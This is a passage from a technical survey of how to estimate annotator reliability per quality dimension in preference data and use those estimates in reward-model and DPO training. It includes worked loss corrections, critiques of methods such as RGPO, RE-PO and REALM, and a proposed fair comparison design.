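They then corrupted 10 percent of the labels on one dimension at a time. Given a corrupted label and an untouched one, their measure identified the corrupted one at least 95 percent of the time on every dimension. But they did not test whether the corruption made the model favor the wrong videos. Random corruption is also easier to detect than a mistake that many annotators share.

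*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) took the opposite approach, adding the same random noise throughout the HelpSteer2 labels and comparing the effects across different kinds of test. With a quarter of the labels corrupted, average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3 to 80.4 percent. Accuracy fell less on safety than on reasoning and difficult chat. Even a weakened reward model can probably tell a refusal from a harmful answer, which is most of what RewardBench's safety test requires. The same flip rate can therefore reduce accuracy more on some dimensions than on others, so a project that knows its flip rate on each dimension still has to test its reward model on each one.

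## Using the reliability estimates in training and checking that they help

A team can use estimates of each annotator's reliability on each dimension in several ways, from taking one person off one task to changing the loss function. The more elaborate methods waste fewer labels but do more damage when the estimates are wrong.

### Dropping or reassigning annotators

The simplest use of the reliability estimates is to stop collecting an annotator's labels on the dimension they judge badly. The nurse keeps labeling harmlessness and the proofreader keeps labeling faithfulness. This works with any training method and needs only a rough ranking of annotators.

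Dropping an annotator from a dimension loses more information when that annotator is more reliable. When two responses are close in quality, a label with flip rate $\varepsilon$ contains about $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ as much information as a clean one. That is 0.64 for an annotator who is right 90 percent of the time, 0.25 at 75 percent and 0.04 at 60 percent. Dropping the 60 percent annotator therefore loses very little, while dropping the 75 percent annotator loses the equivalent of a quarter of a clean label for every label discarded. Specialization also removes overlap between annotators. If only one annotator labels faithfulness, nobody will notice when that annotator gets worse, so everyone should still label a small shared subset.

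*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on simulated control tasks. Like GLAD, the model can reverse the choices of an annotator who is usually wrong. A person who is usually wrong when labeling faithfulness has probably misunderstood the question, and it is safer to ask them than to reverse their answers.

### Probabilities and weights

A latent-class model gives a probability $q$ that response A is better, and the reward model can train on $q$ instead of a hard label, which distinguishes a narrow vote from a unanimous one. But the reward model then learns a reward gap between the responses of $\log(q/(1-q))$, which measures how strong the votes are as evidence, not how much better A is. Four agreeing annotators who are each right 90 percent of the time imply a gap of 8.8, and four who are each right 70 percent of the time imply 3.4, so the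 dimension with weaker annotators still gets smaller gaps.

Another option is to keep every label and multiply its loss by a weight, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests doing with each annotator's consistency score. The choice of weight matters. Suppose half the labels have a flip rate of 10 percent and the other half 40 percent, for an average of 25 percent. Weighting by accuracy (0.9 and 0.6) lowers the effective flip rate only to 22 percent, while weighting by the log odds of being right lowers it to 15 percent. If all annotators are equally unreliable on a dimension, weights don't help, because multiplying every loss by the same number leaves the best reward model unchanged.

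### Correcting the loss

When the flip rate is known, a project can cancel its average effect. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use this loss:

$$\hat\ell = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\text{recorded label}) - \varepsilon\,\ell(\text{opposite label})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose the model scores A two points above B, so the ordinary loss is 0.13 for a label favoring A and 2.13 for a label favoring B. With a flip rate of 30 percent, the corrected losses are −1.37 and 3.63. If A is the right label, it appears in the dataset 70 percent of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.7 × (−1.37) + 0.3 × 3.63 = 0.13, exactly the loss from a clean label. With enough data, the learned score gaps return to their true size, and helpfulness and faithfulness regain their intended balance.

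The corrected loss makes training noisier. Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on the error grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate, or 2.5 at a flip rate of 30 percent. The loss also has no lower bound, so a large model can keep reducing it by widening the gap $\Delta$ on pairs it has memorized. It is more stable to include the flip rate in the predicted probability of the label and minimize $-\log[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(\Delta)+\varepsilon(1-\sigma(\Delta))]$. Chowdhury and colleagues object that the average of this loss differs from the clean loss, but with the right flip rate and enough data its minimum is in the same place.

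The conservative DPO loss resembles the corrected loss but has a plus sign in place of the minus and no division. It shrinks the gaps as a second round of flips would. With flip rates of 10 percent for helpfulness and 30 percent for faithfulness, small helpfulness gaps shrink to 0.64 of their true size and small faithfulness gaps to 0.16, so helpfulness counts four times as heavily instead of twice. Conservative DPO may still reduce overfitting on a single dimension.

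All this depends on the flip rate, which Chowdhury and colleagues assume is known and in practice tune by cross-validation. *CleanRM* notes that rates which vary from item to item generally can't be estimated from noisy labels alone, so it also uses a few clean ones. If the true rate is 30 percent and the estimate is 25, small gaps come out at 0.8 of their true size. If the estimate is 35, they come out at 1.33 times their true size. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), which applies a similar correction directly to rewards, likewise finds that errors in the rates cause errors in scale. These might not matter for a single reward, but they do when a project adds several together.

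Harm labels need two error rates, one for missed harm and one for false alarms. CleanRM's formula replaces a label $y$ (1 for harmful, 0 for safe) with $(y-\nu)/(1-\mu-\nu)$, where $\mu$ is the miss rate and $\nu$ the false-alarm rate. For the annotator who misses 40 percent of harmful responses and flags 2 percent of safe ones, "harmful" becomes 1.69 and "safe" becomes −0.03. These values average 1 over harmful responses and 0 over safe ones. Xu and colleagues argue that flip rates also depend on the example, so two rates per annotator can be too few.

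### Rescaling rewards against gold items

A project can instead leave the labels alone, train one reward model per dimension, and fix the scales afterwards. For each dimension $d$, it collects careful annotators' choices on new pairs and finds the multiplier $b_d$ that best fits:

$$P(\text{careful annotator prefers } A) = \sigma\bigl(b_d\,[r_d(A)-r_d(B)]\bigr)$$

The combined reward is then $\sum_d w_d\,b_d\,r_d$, where $w_d$ is the importance the project assigns to dimension $d$. With flip rates of 10 and 30 percent, the multipliers $b_d$ should be near 1.25 for helpfulness and 2.5 for faithfulness. For the crisp summary of the encyclopedia entry, the learned gap in helpfulness rises from +0.78 to +0.98, and the gap in faithfulness goes from −0.52 to −1.30, so the summary now correctly loses the comparison.

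A single multiplier can't restore large gaps that flips have flattened, and the crisp summary should lose by 0.5, not 0.3. The estimated multiplier is also imprecise. With 200 pairs and learned gaps of about 0.5, an estimate of 2.5 has a 95 percent interval of roughly 1.8 to 3.2. The gold set needs individual choices on close pairs as well as clear ones. If it held only settled answers and the reward model ranked every pair correctly, the best-fitting multiplier would be infinite.

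Reliability estimates can't replace this step. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) estimate rewards and workers' competence together, without gold items, using a model that multiplies the reward gap by competence. Doubling every reward and halving every competence leaves all the model's probabilities unchanged, so they fix the scale by giving the rewards a standard spread. If a project did this on each dimension, a dimension on which responses barely differ would count as much as one on which they differ greatly.

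### RGPO

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) combines inferred labels with weights in a method called RGPO. The method first fits a Dawid–Skene model with three classes (A is better, B is better, or a tie) and scores each annotator's reliability as the average of the three diagonal entries of their confusion matrix. It assigns each pair its most probable class and removes ties from the training set.

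RGPO then weights each remaining pair by how much reliable annotators agree. It leaves out tie votes, weights the rest by reliability, and calculates the entropy $H$ of the result, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. It multiplies the pair's loss by $\tfrac12(\tanh(1-H)+1)$. This weight varies less than the description suggests, from 0.88 for a unanimous pair to 0.50 for an evenly split one. In one example, two annotators preferred one answer to a question about keeping food warm and two preferred the other. RGPO still chose a winner, and the pair kept more than half the influence of a unanimous one.

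The researchers trained two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO. They tested them on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, benchmarks in which a language model compares the trained model's answers with GPT-4's. AlpacaEval 2 also has a version that adjusts for length. These are the win rates for Llama-3-8B with DPO on MultiPref:

| Labels and weights | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
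|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal votes, no weights | 39.51% | 35.55% | 43.70% |
| Equal votes, low-confidence annotations removed | 38.67% | 36.08% | 45.20% |
| Agreement weights only | 38.97% | 35.77% | 42.50% |
| Inferred labels only | 40.13% | 37.48% | 45.40% |
| Full RGPO | 40.74% | 38.30% | 46.60% |

Most of the gain comes from the inferred labels. The weights don't help on their own, but they add about a point on Arena-Hard when combined with the inferred labels. Removing the 4 percent of annotations that annotators had marked as unsure or guesses gives half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard without modeling reliability.

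Across both datasets, RGPO raised 32 of 36 win rates, and Huang and colleagues mark 15 of the gains as statistically significant. All four declines involve Qwen. On MultiPref, its Arena-Hard score fell from 78.2 to 77.1 percent with DPO and from 81.3 to 80.9 with IPO. On HelpSteer2, its unadjusted AlpacaEval 2 score fell by about half a point with each method. Ten of the 15 significant gains occur with SimPO, and the largest of them recover only part of what SimPO training had lost. Training Llama on HelpSteer2 with SimPO alone cut its Arena-Hard score from 36.9 to 6.1 percent, while with RGPO the score was 26.1.

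It is hard to tell how much of RGPO's benefit comes from knowing which annotators are reliable. The share of ties rose from 12.27 percent under equal voting to 29.03 percent under RGPO on MultiPref, and from 11.71 to 31.90 percent on HelpSteer2. Ties are left out of training, so RGPO trained on 7,424 MultiPref pairs instead of 9,177. Huang and colleagues say the method makes training more efficient, but training time and the number of pairs both fell by 19 percent. They did not test an equal-vote model trained without the 3,037 most contested pairs. If that model did as well as RGPO, the benefit would come from discarding ambiguous pairs.

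The paper also says that the reliability scores account for difficulty, so that an annotator who got many ambiguous comparisons isn't unfairly penalized. The plain Dawid–Skene model can't do this because it has no term for difficulty. Suppose two equally skilled people are each right on 95 percent of easy pairs and 65 percent of hard ones. If four fifths of one person's pairs are easy and four fifths of the other's are hard, they will score 89 and 71 percent, even when the true classes are known. The tie class may account for some ambiguous pairs, but it can't help when a pair has a right answer that most people miss.

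This matters most for HelpSteer2, which has no annotator identities. Huang and colleagues used each annotation's position in the list instead, so they modeled six "annotators" for a dataset that about 1,000 people labeled. They argue that the positions differ enough to be useful, because scores in the first three are higher and steadier, while the next two show larger gaps between responses. But HelpSteer2's collectors added a fourth and fifth annotator only when the first three differed widely. The positions therefore probably differ because the later ones contain harder items, not because different people filled them.

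RGPO used only the helpfulness labels from both datasets. MultiPref also has truthfulness and harmlessness labels from the same annotators, so the study could have compared the dimensions but didn't.

### RE-PO and REALM

*RE-PO* estimates reliability during training instead of beforehand. For each label, it calculates the probability that the label is right:

$$w_i = \frac{p_i\,\eta_j}{p_i\,\eta_j+(1-p_i)(1-\eta_j)}$$

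Here $p_i$ is the probability that the language model being trained assigns to the recorded preference, and $\eta_j$ is the annotator's reliability. Training uses $w_i$ as a soft label and moves $\eta_j$ towards the average $w_i$ of that annotator's labels. If the model gives a preference a probability of 0.2 and the annotator's reliability is 0.9, $w_i$ is 0.69. The method doesn't need two labels per pair, because the model's prediction takes the place of a second annotator's label.

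On MultiPref, most of RE-PO's 227 reliability estimates ended near 1, but some ended much lower, whether the starting value was 0.80 or 0.99. RE-PO had a higher length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than plain DPO, at 41.1 percent versus 36.7 for Llama-3-8B and 31.8 versus 28.8 for Mistral-7B. RE-PO also did better under a second LLM judge.

Yet the largest gain came from data with no annotator identities. On a dataset of AI preferences, RE-PO treated all the labels as one annotator's work and raised Mistral's length-adjusted win rate from 28.5 to 35.5 percent, so modeling differences between annotators can't explain the gain. The paper doesn't report the single-annotator version on MultiPref, so it's unclear whether the 227 separate reliabilities helped there. Starting the reliability at 0.75 or 0.99 instead of 0.9 also reduces the seven-point gain to about 2.5 points, and the main results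 use the setting that did best on this same benchmark.

The proof that RE-PO recovers annotators' true reliabilities assumes that the model's preferences are already well calibrated. If the model prefers fluent but made-up claims, RE-PO will assign low reliability to a proofreader who rejects them.

In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) come closer to a like-for-like comparison, although they test classification instead of preferences. They trained small language models on the same crowd labels, processed in different ways. On comments labeled toxic, neutral or healthy, one model reached 66.6 percent accuracy with majority-vote labels, 69.9 with Dawid–Skene labels, 70.8 with all the raw labels, and 73.1 when it learned each annotator's reliability during training. They had picked the annotators who agreed most and least with the gold labels, which exaggerates the benefit of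 learning reliability. The methods tied when the raters were trained and of similar quality.

REALM can also learn a separate reliability for each annotator on each task. In a simulation where each of three annotators was good at only one of three question sets, this raised one model's accuracy to 61.4 percent, from 54.9 percent with untreated labels. The simulation did not compare this with learning a single reliability per annotator. REALM's estimates are poor on questions with two possible answers, where it estimated a simulated annotator's reliability as 0.28 when the true value was 0.9. Such estimates may rank annotators correctly but still be useless as flip rates.

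*E³mo-Bench* (2026), an emotion benchmark, estimates each annotator's reliability on each emotional dimension, but uses the estimates to score the benchmark's items rather than for training. None of these studies shows that estimating reliability separately for each dimension improves training.

### Whose judgment counts as the test

RGPO and RE-PO both rely on LLM judges to measure their gains. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that this would work for faithfulness. Jha selected the 2,885 of 10,461 MultiPref comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two groups still gave different labels on 23.6 percent of these comparisons (counting ties) and named opposite winners on 9.2 percent. In the MT-Bench human judgments, the benchmark's creators and recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5 percent of 246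 comparable items.

The 9.2 percent is probably a low estimate, since unanimous pairs tend to be easier. The two experts disagree half the time, so estimates for the whole dataset range from 2.5 to 29.8 percent depending on how one breaks ties, and the expert label isn't necessarily correct.

Model rankings can hide these differences. The six models in MultiPref rank in the same order whichever group's labels Jha uses. But when the data were resampled, at least one model changed place 28 percent of the time, and the estimate for a ranking of ten models is 86 percent.

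Jha then asked three open models from two vendors to judge a sample of the same comparisons. Counting only items on which a judge gave the same answer in both orders, they matched the crowd more often than the experts:

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

The lean is modest. In the analysis Jha had planned as primary, it falls to 2–4 points, and two of the three intervals reach zero. The most erratic judge leans the most, and Jha withdrew an earlier explanation that predicted the opposite. The study also doesn't separate the dimensions, so it can't show that the experts were better at judging truth.

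Still, human judges could miss a real improvement in faithfulness. Suppose better labels make a model faithful on 10 percent of prompts where it used to invent something, and change nothing else. A judge who notices every invention would prefer the new model 55 percent of the time, but one who notices only one in five would prefer it 51 percent of the time. One in five is the most that Hosking and colleagues' crowd annotators noticed for factual errors. On a benchmark of 500 prompts, the margin of error is over 4 points, so a 1-point preference would be too small to detect.

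The main check should therefore be gold items for each dimension that aren't used to estimate reliabilities or rescale rewards. Deliberately flipping labels is a useful second check. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) tests its estimator by reversing 0, 5, 10 or 20 percent of labels. If a project's estimated flip rate is 10 percent, reversing a random 20 percent of labels should raise it to 26 percent. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which estimates the probability that each label has flipped, gave reversed labels an average probability of 0.47 and untouched ones 0.20. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also checks whether the pairs it corrects are the flipped ones. Passing such a test is necessary but not sufficient, because it doesn't cover mistakes that annotators share.

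### A fair comparison

The comparison needs one set of labels from identified annotators on at least two dimensions, with labels on each dimension from several people. From these, a project makes four versions of the training data:

1. majority vote on each dimension;
2. labels inferred with one reliability per annotator;
3. labels inferred with a separate reliability for each annotator on each dimension;
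4. labels inferred with partial pooling.

Each version should drop the same number of its least certain pairs, so that no version does better just by discarding more. The base model, training steps and tuning effort should also match, and each version needs several random seeds (Huang and colleagues list only one). A fifth version, which shuffles the separate reliabilities among annotators, would show how much of any gain comes from matching the weights to the right annotators rather than from the procedure itself.

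Before training, the project should count the labels that differ between versions 2 and 3. If almost none differ, training can't show a benefit, and one reliability estimate per annotator is enough.

The first result to report is label accuracy on gold items for each dimension. The second is reward model accuracy on gold pairs, including pairs where one response is more helpful and the other more faithful, since these show whether a model balances the two dimensions wrongly. Finally, experts with access to the sources should judge responses from the trained language models without knowing which model produced each one. If two reward models disagree on 40 of 400 gold pairs, one has to be right on at least 27 of the 40 to be convincingly better, a difference of 3.5 percentage points in accuracy. Smaller gains need more gold pairs. It also helps to write down in advance what result would count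 as failure, as Jha did.

MultiPref could be used for a first attempt, but its labels may contain halo error, so finding no benefit there would be weak evidence against estimating reliability separately for each dimension.

### Signs of failure

Several warning signs are visible before the final results:

- Annotators with few labels have the most extreme reliabilities. Huang and colleagues traced their lowest scores to this, and stronger pooling is the usual remedy.
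- The method reverses or ignores most annotators on one dimension. Hosseini and colleagues' method judges annotators against the reward it is learning and needs a reliable majority. In REALM's simulations with an unreliable majority, Dawid–Skene labels produced 19.4 percent accuracy on a four-choice test, below guessing.
- An estimated flip rate approaches one half. The corrected loss then divides by a number close to zero, and a few labels can dominate training.
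- The share of ties or discarded pairs jumps on one topic, so the reward model no longer learns about it.
- The average harm label, and with it the safety policy, shifts after reweighting.
- Estimated reliabilities track agreement with the starting model but not accuracy on gold items.
- Benchmark win rates rise while faithfulness on gold items stays flat or falls. The project should then trust the gold items and look at whether the reward model has started to favor length or confidence.
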